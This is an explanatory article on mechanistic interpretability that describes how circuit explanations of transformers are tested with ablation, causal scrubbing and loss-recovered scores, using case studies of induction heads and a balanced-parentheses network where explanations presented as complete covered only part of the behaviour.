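# Partial mechanistic explanations presented as complete accounts

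## What a complete explanation would be, and how coverage is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a trained network is a very large collection of numbers with no documentation. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what specific parts of the network compute and how those parts combine to produce the output. Researchers have offered such explanations for behaviours ranging from adding two numbers to continuing a repeated phrase. Some of the best known were presented as accounts of a whole mechanism, either in the original papers or in work that cited them, but later measurements found that they covered only part of it.

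Gaps of this kind are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), puts incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis. A researcher may find a computation that contributes to a behaviour but miss others that also contribute. The researcher will then find it hard to tell whether that computation is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms working together.

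### The parts of a transformer

Most of the explanations concern transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer usually contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at one word can copy something from an earlier word. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position separately, using a layer of neurons. The numbers that any part of the network produces on a given input are called that part's activation.

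Components do not overwrite each other's work. Each one adds its output to a running sum at its position, which researchers call the residual stream, and the network computes its prediction from the final value of that sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps:

final sum = the token's own numbers + the outputs of all attention heads + the outputs of all MLP layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, based their analysis of transformers on this additive structure, which lets a researcher split a prediction into contributions from named components. The components still depend on one another, because each takes its input from the sum as it stands at that layer. An early head can therefore affect the prediction directly, through its own term, or indirectly, by changing what a later component receives.

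A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Presenting a circuit as complete adds the claim that the network's other components do not matter for that task. This second claim often goes unstated. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists it among the assumptions of one widely used method, which requires that "the targeted components account for all causal pathways".

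### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to test the claim that nothing outside a circuit matters. They replace a component's activation, and if performance collapses, the component matters. If performance holds when they ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient for the task, at least under that test.

The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is the crudest choice, and it is arbitrary because a zero may still convey information to downstream components. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, while resampling ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Suppose a component produces 2 on half of all inputs and 8 on the other half. Mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never takes. Resampling sets it to 2 or 8 at random, so the value is realistic but unrelated to the current input.

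Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete the information that varies across the reference inputs but keep the information that is constant across them. If every test sentence follows the same template, the ablated components still supply whatever the network has computed about the template, so the circuit only has to account for what differs between sentences.

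Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for resampling when it published the testing method *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. It objected that zero and mean ablation push the network into states it would never normally reach, with unpredictable effects on measured performance, and that a fixed value removes variation the network may rely on. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They argue that an unrealistic value can matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that it should then hurt performance far more often than help. They concede that mean ablation is the weaker test, and report that the resampling condition was much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

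A coverage score depends on both the circuit and the method of ablation. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched in every respect. When they varied the method themselves, apparently minor changes often produced significantly different scores for faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes this dependence in its definition of completeness, under which an explanation is "approximately complete" only for a given behaviour and a given distribution of replacement values. (A stricter formal test for circuits compares the circuit and the model as parts are removed from both.) The 2026 work adds that a minimal explanation may omit parts that matter on rare inputs.

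### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating the rest of the network tests which components matter, but not whether they do what researchers believe they do. Causal scrubbing tests both by simultaneously making every replacement of activations that an explanation implies should be harmless, then measuring the damage.

A small example, adapted from *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, shows the procedure. A network receives three numbers and should output "yes" if the first or second is at least 3. Parts A, B and C feed a final part, D, which produces the output. The proposed explanation is that A checks only whether the first number is at least 3, B checks only whether the second is, and D outputs "yes" if either is. According to this explanation, C and the third number play no role.

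1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes".
2. Work backwards from D, starting with A. The first number, 5, passes A's check. Draw at random another input whose first number also passes, say (8, 0, 4), and give A the 8 in place of the 5.
3. Since A supposedly ignores the second and third numbers, fill those in from some unrelated input.
4. Treat B the same way with a separate draw. The 6 passes its check, so a 4 from the input (1, 4, 9) may replace it, and the other two numbers can come from anywhere.
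5. Run C on any input at all.
6. Let D compute an answer from this patchwork, and compare it with the correct answer for the original (5, 6, 7).
7. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the results.

If the explanation is right, both checks still pass and D still outputs "yes". In a deeper network, the same procedure continues back through the layers, drawing new samples along every path from output to input.

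Now suppose the task's threshold for the first number were 6, and the network had learned this rule perfectly, but the researchers still believed the threshold was 3. On the input (7, 1, 4), the network correctly answers "yes". Scrubbing may replace the 7 with a 4, because both are at least 3. A's check now fails, B's fails as well, and D answers "no". These errors accumulate in the average, which shows that the explanation is wrong somewhere but not which claim is wrong.

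The method can only swap in inputs that the dataset contains, so it cannot test a claim about a property that only one input has. It also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure infeasible, as Miller and colleagues note. Redwood Research also gave examples of false or incomplete explanations that would pass the test.

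### Loss recovered

Causal scrubbing ends with a loss, a number measuring how badly a model predicts, where lower is better. A raw loss is hard to interpret, so researchers place it on a scale between two others. One is the model's own loss when nobody has tampered with it. The other is a reference loss, which counts as zero percent explained. Loss recovered is the share of the distance between them that the explanation restores:

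loss recovered = (reference loss − tested loss) / (reference loss − model's loss)

In an invented example, the model's own loss is 3.0, the reference loss is 5.0, and the loss after scrubbing is 3.5. The explanation recovers (5.0 − 3.5) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 75%, of the difference between the reference loss and the model's own loss.

The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If scrubbing had raised the loss to 5.4, above the reference, the score would be −20%. If it had produced a loss of 2.9, slightly better than the model's own, the score would be 105%. A score above 100% can occur when the swaps disable something that was raising the model's loss on these inputs.

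The score also depends on the choice of reference loss. With a reference loss of 4.0 instead of 5.0, the same explanation of the same model recovers 50%. Redwood Research obtained its reference by shuffling the correct labels, so that the model's answers no longer had any connection to the questions. A confident model then does worse than a sensible guesser with no information, and the high reference loss makes every explanation look better. Chan and colleagues called the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and more of an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. That concession became part of a longer dispute over what the score measures.

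Barez and colleagues define the sufficiency of a set of components as the performance that remains when they ablate everything else, divided by the full model's performance. Zero sufficiency means that no measured performance remains, whereas zero loss recovered means that performance equals the chosen reference, so 75% on one scale cannot be compared with 75% on the other.

### Missing accuracy and missing specificity

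An explanation can be partial because it fails to reproduce the behaviour. In the mistaken threshold example, the network performs worse when researchers run it in a way their explanation allows. Loss recovered is meant to detect this failure, and the shortfall from 100% is a rough sign of missed pathways or misdescribed features.

An explanation can also reproduce the behaviour perfectly while leaving parts as black boxes. In the three-number network, the account of A, B, C and D could be replaced with the single true claim that the network answers "yes" when the first or second number is at least 3. Causal scrubbing would then permit swaps only between whole inputs that have the same answer, so all four parts would keep working together undisturbed, and the score would be 100%. But the claim doesn't explain how the network arrives at its answer. It lacks specificity, which is the amount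 of detail an explanation commits to.

A more detailed explanation usually scores lower, because every further claim about what a part does allows more swaps. Researchers can therefore often raise a score by making the explanation vaguer. At the extreme, the entire network is, as Miller and colleagues observe, a perfectly faithful and complete "circuit" for anything it does, but it explains nothing. Chan and colleagues preferred more specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not define how to measure specificity. A coverage score therefore needs to come with a description of what the explanation left unexplained.

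An explanation can also match a model's behaviour and be wrong about its mechanism. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps match as well. The distinction matters most when researchers train a simpler substitute for part of a model, because the substitute can produce the right output through different internal steps.

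### What "presented as complete" can mean

A claim of completeness may appear in a paper's abstract, in its body, or only in later work that cites it, and the three often differ. Authors have frequently stated the gaps in their explanations themselves, but further into the paper than the main claim.

In a recent example, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights, the connections between parts, are zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Their introduction makes a stronger claim than their appendix fully supports. In the introduction they describe circuits "that we can fully understand even at the lowest levels of abstraction", but in the appendix they write that the circuits "are not fully faithful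 by the standards of causal scrubbing". Activations that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable on some tasks, but not uniformly.

Elhage and colleagues were open about the limits of their work. They studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when the language model GPT-3 had 96 layers and included MLPs. They called their lack of progress on MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". Any impression that they gave a complete account therefore has to come from later readers. One *Causal Scrubbing* author complained of such a misreading, writing that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, were not the simple circuit "which many people claimed".

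## Induction heads: a standard account that recovered 35% of the loss

Language models are good at continuing text that repeats itself. If a story has mentioned "Mrs. Dursley" and the text now reads "Mrs.", a model will give "Dursley" a high probability. Researchers call this induction and write it as the rule "after A B ... A, predict B". Elhage and colleagues named the attention heads that do this "induction heads", and their account of how two heads combine to do it became one of the best-known mechanistic explanations of a language model. Redwood Research later tested a very similar account on a small model and recovered about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

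### How an induction head works

An attention head computes three lists of numbers at every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each earlier position j from the current position i by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score(i, j) = query at i · key at j

The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the running sum at position i. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

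To continue A B ... A, a head at the second A has to attend to B. The difficulty is that B is the right place only because of the token before it, and a first-layer head computes its key at B from B alone. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before. It copies that token's identity forward, so the position of B now also holds the information that A came before it.
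2. An induction head in the second layer has a query at the second A that represents A. Its key at B represents "A came just before". The two match, so the head attends to B.
3. The head's value at B represents B itself. The head adds this to the running sum at the second A, which raises the probability of B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, supported this reasoning by altering the architecture so that each key could blend in the key from the previous position, which a single layer can't otherwise do. One-layer models normally improve little as they get further into a text, but with the altered keys they developed the same sharp improvement as deeper models.

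The two-head circuit would work if an engineer built it by hand, but a trained model may not use only this circuit. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, the second layer reads the sum of the token's embedding (the numbers that represent it) and the outputs of the eight first-layer heads. According to the standard account, the keys, queries and values each depend on only one of these nine terms: the keys on the output of the previous-token head, and the queries and values on the embedding.

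### What Anthropic's researchers claimed

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic measured how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head in one two-layer model without MLP layers. They reported a significant connection only through the keys, and only from one first-layer head. They also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They described the wiring as the "minimal way to create an induction head" and noted that such heads "can be more complicated than this".

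Chris Olah, a co-author, later published a correction. A bug in the software that measured connections between heads had picked up the previous-token connection strongly while filtering out others. The corrected figure showed more connections, including two induction heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens. The previous-token connection remained as important as before, but the evidence that it was the only one had come partly from the bug.

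Olsson and colleagues made the stronger claim about coverage, crediting the 2021 work in their introduction with a "near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models function. Later in the paper, they wrote that the 2021 work had reverse-engineered only a single induction head, and that they could not yet do the same in models with MLP layers. They also reported signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the induction head, which shifts them forward by one.

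They made a different claim about large models, arguing that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect". For this claim, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, regardless of its wiring.

The first sign of the gap appeared in comments published with the 2022 paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research had replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact A B ... A matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, as in A B C ... A B, recovered another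 10%. These rules describe only where the head attends, not how it computes that, and they still left about a quarter of the loss unrecovered.

### Redwood Research's test

Later in 2022, Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test the wiring. Its model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from their attention patterns. They tested the model on web text, but only at tokens where a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than word-pair statistics do. This selection favoured the account, which scored lower when tested on all tokens.

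The model's loss on these examples was 0.160. When the researchers gave the two induction heads unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. The induction heads therefore contribute the difference, 0.053, and every percentage in the experiment is a share of it. A score of 0% means the explanation does no better than feeding the induction heads unrelated text.

The researchers then tested the three parts of the account separately:

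- **Values.** They took the first-layer outputs that feed the values from an unrelated text and kept only the embeddings from the real one. This recovered 90%.
- **Queries.** The same replacement on the query side recovered 51%.
- **Keys.** They kept only the previous-token head's output, and only the part that comes from the token immediately before. This recovered 79%.

With all three replacements made at once, the model recovered 35% of the loss. The standard account lowered the loss from 0.213 to about 0.194, whereas a full account would have lowered it to 0.160.

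### Repairing the account

Redwood Research then revised the explanation in steps, using each shortfall as a clue to what was missing.

Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the running sum. An induction head can learn to read this copy along with the original. The researchers therefore let the induction heads use all the first-layer heads, but with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text, so that only the heads' typical effect on the current or previous token remained. This raised the score to 62%.

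Next they allowed the queries and keys to draw on the last three tokens, which covers longer matches. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and both "D" and "urs" help to identify the earlier occurrence. The score rose to 76%.

The remaining problem was the borrowed attention patterns. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so a pattern from another text puts their attention in the wrong places. The previous-token head also sometimes departs from its usual pattern. When the researchers ran these four heads normally for the queries and keys, the score reached 91%, but this version leaves the four heads unexplained.

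The researchers preferred a more specific version, although it scored 86%, five points lower than the previous one. A first-layer head that attends to copies of a token produces the same output as one that attends to the token itself, because all the copies have the same embedding. So for the queries, the researchers treated the three same-token heads as if they always attended to the current token, and took any deviation from this from an unrelated text. For the keys, they went back to the typical patterns over the last three tokens.

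A further revision added a crude rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark, "a" or "an". This raised the share of the loss recovered to 89%, though the researchers acknowledged that the rule was partly wrong. They did not consider any of these explanations fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

### How partial claims compound

The three separate scores for the standard account predict the joint score quite well if they are multiplied:

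0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36

The measured figure was 35%. The same calculation comes within about a percentage point for each of the four main revisions.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | Product | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Last three tokens added | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
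| Four heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Same-token heads idealised | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

The recovered fractions would be expected to multiply if each faulty claim removed a fixed share of whatever the others had left intact. An induction head has to attend to the right place and copy the right thing, so an error in one step reduces the benefit of getting the other right. Claims that seem fairly accurate individually can therefore make a poor explanation together. If the pattern held for longer explanations, ten claims that each recovered 90% of the loss would together recover only 35%.

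But this pattern comes from one set of figures, and it fails in a closely related experiment. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, tested a similar account on a two-layer model of the same design. The claims about values, queries and keys scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%. Their product is about 17%, but the measured joint score was 28.2%. Part of the reason may be that three errors do less combined damage when they fall on the same tokens than when they are independent.

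The scores are also calculated differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used all tokens and measured the absolute change in loss on each one, so an explanation lost credit whenever it made the model better or worse than the original. One of their examples shows why this is stricter than comparing average losses. An article mentions the "Newport Folk" Festival and then "Newport" again. The original model predicts "Folk" by induction, but the next word is "Jazz", so a model whose induction heads work badly has a lower loss on that word. In an average, this accidental gain would offset damage elsewhere, but under the absolute measure it counts as a mismatch.

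Their own revisions raised the joint score from 28.2% to 48.6%, then 55.2%, and finally 73.5%. The last increase came from finding that one of the two induction heads also does what they called parroting. It raises the probability that earlier tokens will appear again, regardless of what preceded them, with more weight on tokens that tend to repeat. Before they added this, the explanation left 0.777 of a possible 1.444 unexplained on text where copying any earlier token helps, compared with 0.219 of 0.907 on text where induction helps. Some of the shortfall in such tests therefore comes from other things the induction heads do, which an account of induction doesn't cover.

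### How far the result contradicts the published claims

Redwood Research described the hypothesis it tested only as "similar to" the one in the 2022 paper, and reported that the results had not surprised its researchers much. Before revealing how much of the loss the hypothesis recovered, they described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper and asked them to guess the figure. The guesses were roughly right, so these people evidently did not believe that the simple wiring was the complete explanation. The 2021 paper had already mentioned heads that match further back than one token, which is one of the things the revisions had to add.

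The 35% figure counts against calling the explanation a "near-complete account", but not against the claims that induction heads exist, that they continue repeated sequences, or that the previous-token head is their main source of keys. The explanation names the right heads in a two-layer model but, taken literally, misses most of what they contribute, so it is a good sketch of the central pathway.

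The simple version has persisted in later summaries. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe the pair of heads as "sufficient to implement the induction behaviour in the two-layer small model", and say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. A model containing only these two heads could do induction, but Redwood's figures show that the pair is not enough to reproduce what trained induction heads do, and that the mechanism is already more complex in a two-layer model.

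### What later work has added

In simple enough settings, the standard account appears to be complete. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to read a list of labeled items and then give the label of one item. Under simplifying assumptions, including weights that start at zero, they proved that training a stripped-down version of the network can change only 19 independent quantities. In practice only three of them grew, and these matched the standard account exactly. Each label attends to the item before it, the final item attends to the label whose item matches, and the network outputs that label. When the researchers allowed only these three quantities to change, the network learned slightly faster. But their networks had one head per layer, so the second head could read from only one other head, and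 matching was the only thing to learn from the data. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) likewise found a clean division on an artificial copying task, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both appearing as the loss dropped.

Even on an artificial task, a model with more heads can use several of them for induction. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer to label images from examples. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Keeping only the strongest gave about 98% accuracy, and so did removing it and keeping the rest. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and each could by itself support at least one of the strongest induction heads. A researcher who removed heads one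 at a time would wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing. The model's algorithm matches the standard account, but a circuit of one previous-token head and one induction head would leave out most of the heads that implement it.

There is evidence that previous-token heads are necessary for induction in larger language models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports removing eight or nine of these heads from each of three open models with a billion or more parameters. Accuracy on artificial induction sequences fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30%, so the result is less clear. All three models started from very low accuracy, so the test had little room to detect partial effects.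 It also can't show that previous-token heads are sufficient.

The circuit also varies with the type of model. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so the position to be predicted contains only a mask, whose embedding cannot supply a useful query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six such models and found that first-layer heads attending to a neighbouring token supply both the query and the key. The induction head then matches the neighbours of the blank with the neighbours of the source. This pathway added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention scores, and no other pathway added more than 2.4.

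In Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrote that "it's unclear how these heads perform the induction mechanism", more than three years after the original account. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, continues a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". They broke attention scores down into interactions between features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

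The researchers found that, much as in the standard account, some heads carry information from "Aunt" forward to "Sally", and later heads use it to find "Sally" again. But the earlier heads select their target by content, matching first names with the titles that precede them. The researchers left the role of position for future work. The later heads combine a preference for any name with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

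When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two matches operated at once. One linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary", as the standard account predicts, and the other linked the general idea of an aunt's name in both places. Kamath and colleagues called even this description "a dramatic oversimplification", because they saw several other interactions contributing to the same scores.

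## Balanced parentheses: 72% of the loss recovered, yet worse than a constant guess

Redwood Research also tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer whose only task is to decide whether the parentheses in a string match up. This network should be easier to explain fully than induction heads, which do several jobs at once. A programmer could write a suitable algorithm in a few lines, and the researchers had already worked out by hand how they thought the network did it. Their most detailed explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed network's predictions were still worse than giving every string the same probability of being balanced.

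### The task and the proposed algorithm

The string `(())` is balanced, because every opening parenthesis has a later closing one to match it. The strings `)(` and `(()` are not. One way to check is to read from right to left with a counter, adding one at each closing parenthesis and subtracting one at each opening parenthesis. A balanced string passes two tests:

- **Equal count:** the counter ends at zero, so there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
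- **Nesting:** the counter never falls below zero along the way. If it does, some opening parenthesis has nothing left to close it.

The string `())(` has two parentheses of each kind, so it passes the equal-count test. But the counter, running from right to left, goes −1, 0, 1, 0, and the string fails the nesting test at the first step because nothing closes the final parenthesis.

The researchers believed that, instead of keeping a counter, the network computes at each position the share of parentheses from there to the end of the string that are opening ones. A string passes the equal-count test if this share is exactly 0.5 for the whole string, and the nesting test if the share never exceeds 0.5. For `())(`, the shares from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the string again fails the nesting test at the first step.

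The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and the heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. It takes strings of up to 40 parentheses and gives its answer at a marker placed before the first parenthesis. The researchers tested it on randomly generated strings, on which it was 99.99% accurate, and left out a set of harder strings on which it performed poorly.

### Which heads do what

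The researchers labelled each head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. They proposed this division of labour:

1. Head 0.0 attends about equally to the current position and all later ones. It writes in one direction for opening parentheses and in almost exactly the opposite direction for closing ones, so its average output encodes the share.
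2. The MLP layers in the first two layers turn the shares into passes and fails. They compute the equal-count result at the first parenthesis and a nesting result at every position.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the equal-count result from the first parenthesis to the starting marker.
4. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting test passed at every position and writes the outcome to the same marker.

The researchers already had evidence that this explanation was incomplete. According to it, head 2.0 should treat strings that fail only the nesting test as balanced, but for about half of them the head pushed the answer towards "unbalanced". Head 2.1 sometimes treated strings that failed both tests as balanced.

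### Broad claims and a hidden mistake

The first experiment, 1a, tested only what heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 contribute directly to the answer. For each string, the researchers took the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from other strings with the same equal-count result, and the output of head 2.1 from another string with the same nesting result. Everything else that fed directly into the answer came from an unrelated string. The loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.52. Shuffling the labels gave a reference loss of 4.30, so the explanation recovered 88% of the loss.

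Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. This check is redundant, because any string that starts with a closing parenthesis fails at least one of the other tests. Experiment 1a didn't account for this check, so it could replace a head's output on a balanced string with its output on `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but starts with the wrong one. The head would then signal "unbalanced". Experiment 1b ruled out such swaps. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones, and the score rose to 93%.

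The score for 1a gave little sign of this mistake. The test the researchers had attributed to the heads usually agrees with the one the heads perform, so most swaps did no harm, and 88% does not look obviously bad. The researchers acknowledged that someone who saw only that result would not have known the claim needed correcting. They already suspected the extra check from their earlier work, and the comparison with 1b confirmed it. They expected their other claims to contain similar errors about exactly which inputs pass a component's test.

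They did suggest looking for such errors by running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether a particular component receives swapped activations. This shows which swaps hurt performance, and a researcher can then look for what the harmful inputs have in common.

### Adding detail lowered the score

Experiments 1a and 1b did not specify how the heads obtain their information. In 2a, the researchers added the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the equal-count result from head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis and use the token itself to determine how the string starts. The score fell from 93% to 88%.

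The 88% score is less impressive when compared with a control experiment. When the researchers took head 0.0's output from a random string, the score was still 84%, so the information that supposedly drives the equal-count test added only about four points. One likely reason is that head 2.1 received suitable inputs in both cases and could detect many unbalanced strings by itself.

In 2b, they replaced head 0.0's output with a formula based on the share of opening parentheses, and let whatever the formula missed come from any string. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the claim that the head encodes the share along a single direction. 2a had already tested whether the researchers had the right share for each string, and 2b adds no evidence on that point.

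The nesting test was harder to explain. In 3a, the researchers drew head 2.1's input at each position from a different string, requiring only that the strings agreed on whether the nesting test passed at that position. The score fell to 77%. Head 2.1 detects a failure at any position, so one misleading input can flip the answer. If 2% of supposedly harmless inputs carried some sign of failure, a string of 40 parentheses would contain at least one such input about 55% of the time. The network did become heavily biased towards "unbalanced", and its loss on balanced strings reached 3.61.

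Part of the problem was that the description of head 0.0 left out the small amount of attention it gives to earlier positions. In 3b, the researchers adjusted the share to include this attention, and the score rose to 84%. The adjusted nesting test gives different results only for some strings that already fail the equal-count test, so the full algorithm still classifies every string correctly.

In two further experiments, a more specific claim than 3a scored higher, although adding detail usually lowers the score. The researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into separate parts and drew the parts from different strings. The two versions scored 81% and 84%, compared with 77% for 3a, because mixing the parts diluted the stray signs of failure. The researchers did not accept the improvement as genuine, because the same claim implies that drawing all the parts from one string should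 be harmless, and doing so reproduces 3a's lower score. They proposed letting an adversary choose among the swaps that an explanation allows, so that a lucky choice of sampling could not raise the score.

Finally, experiment 4 combined the detailed accounts of both tests, 2b and 3b. The loss was 1.22 and the score 72%. The researchers observed that this loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68. But both of those include the 0.30 loss from the broad claim in 1b, so the sum counts it twice. If the two sets of added details had increased the loss independently, the combined loss would have been about 0.91. Together, they therefore increased the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

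Even this version leaves out how the MLP layers turn shares into passes and fails, and which neurons take part. The researchers also had early evidence of a missing route, in which head 1.1 detects some nesting failures and passes the information to head 2.0 through the first parenthesis. They said the 72% score showed that important pieces were missing, but they also concluded that they had captured much of what the network was doing and that the score reflected this.

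### Comparing the explanation with a constant guess

That conclusion depends on what counts as zero. The loss in these experiments is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over strings. About 26% of the test strings are balanced. Someone who knew only this could give every string a 26% chance of being balanced, without looking at it, and would get a loss of

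−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

This is less than half the combined explanation's loss of 1.22. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would itself "recover"

(4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 87%

If the constant guess is the reference instead, the combined explanation scores

(0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003) ≈ −113%

The table compares all the experiments with both references. The scores in the fourth column and the row for the constant guess follow from the published losses and the 26% figure.

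| Experiment | Loss | Recovered, shuffled-label reference | Recovered, constant-guess reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| 1b: broad claim with starting check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| 1a: broad claim | 0.52 | 88% | 9% | 88% |
| 2b: formula for head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| 2a: source of the count | 0.55 | 88% | 4% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% | 74% |
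| 3b: nesting by position, adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| 3c: inputs split into four parts | 0.69 | 84% | −20% | 87% |
| 3d: inputs split into two parts | 0.81 | 81% | −41% | 87% |
| 3a: nesting by position | 0.97 | 77% | −69% | 85% |
| 4: 2b and 3b combined | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | −651% | 61% |

Only 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b have a lower loss than the constant guess. The advantages of 1a, 2a and 2b are too small to be sure of, at 0.02 to 0.05 when each loss has a standard error of about 0.04. Experiment 1a had losses of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, barely better than the constant guess's 1.35 and 0.30. Only 1b is clearly ahead, and it doesn't specify how the three heads obtain their information. Every version that breaks down the nesting test by position does worse than the constant guess.

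Changing the reference doesn't change the ranking of the explanations, but it changes how large the differences look. One percentage point on Redwood's scale, where shuffled labels count as zero, corresponds to about seven and a half points on a scale where the constant guess counts as zero. The correction between 1a and 1b changes the score by only five points on Redwood's scale but by nearly 40 on the other. Experiment 1a would have scored 9% on that scale, which would have been a much stronger hint that something was wrong.

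Redwood Research used shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and a researcher with no idea could only propose that the guesses have nothing to do with the inputs. Shuffling the labels tests that proposal. The resulting loss is a reasonable starting point for comparing explanations of the same network, but a poor one for judging how much of the network's skill an explanation accounts for, because a model can get most of the way from 4.30 to zero without using the input.

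*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion among researchers, raises a similar problem with language models. One participant pointed out that if the scale for loss recovered starts from a model with ablated components, GPT-2, a small early model, is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score highly without covering anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2.

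### The authors' defence and the reply

A co-author later acknowledged the problem in a comment on the published results. They gave the 0.573 figure, called a constant guesser "a rock", and said the team should probably have included the comparison. They also argued that the 72% result was still meaningful, because the network's predictions are very confident and scrubbing doesn't make them less so. The swapped activations are real ones from other strings, so the heads' signals stay strong even when they are wrong.

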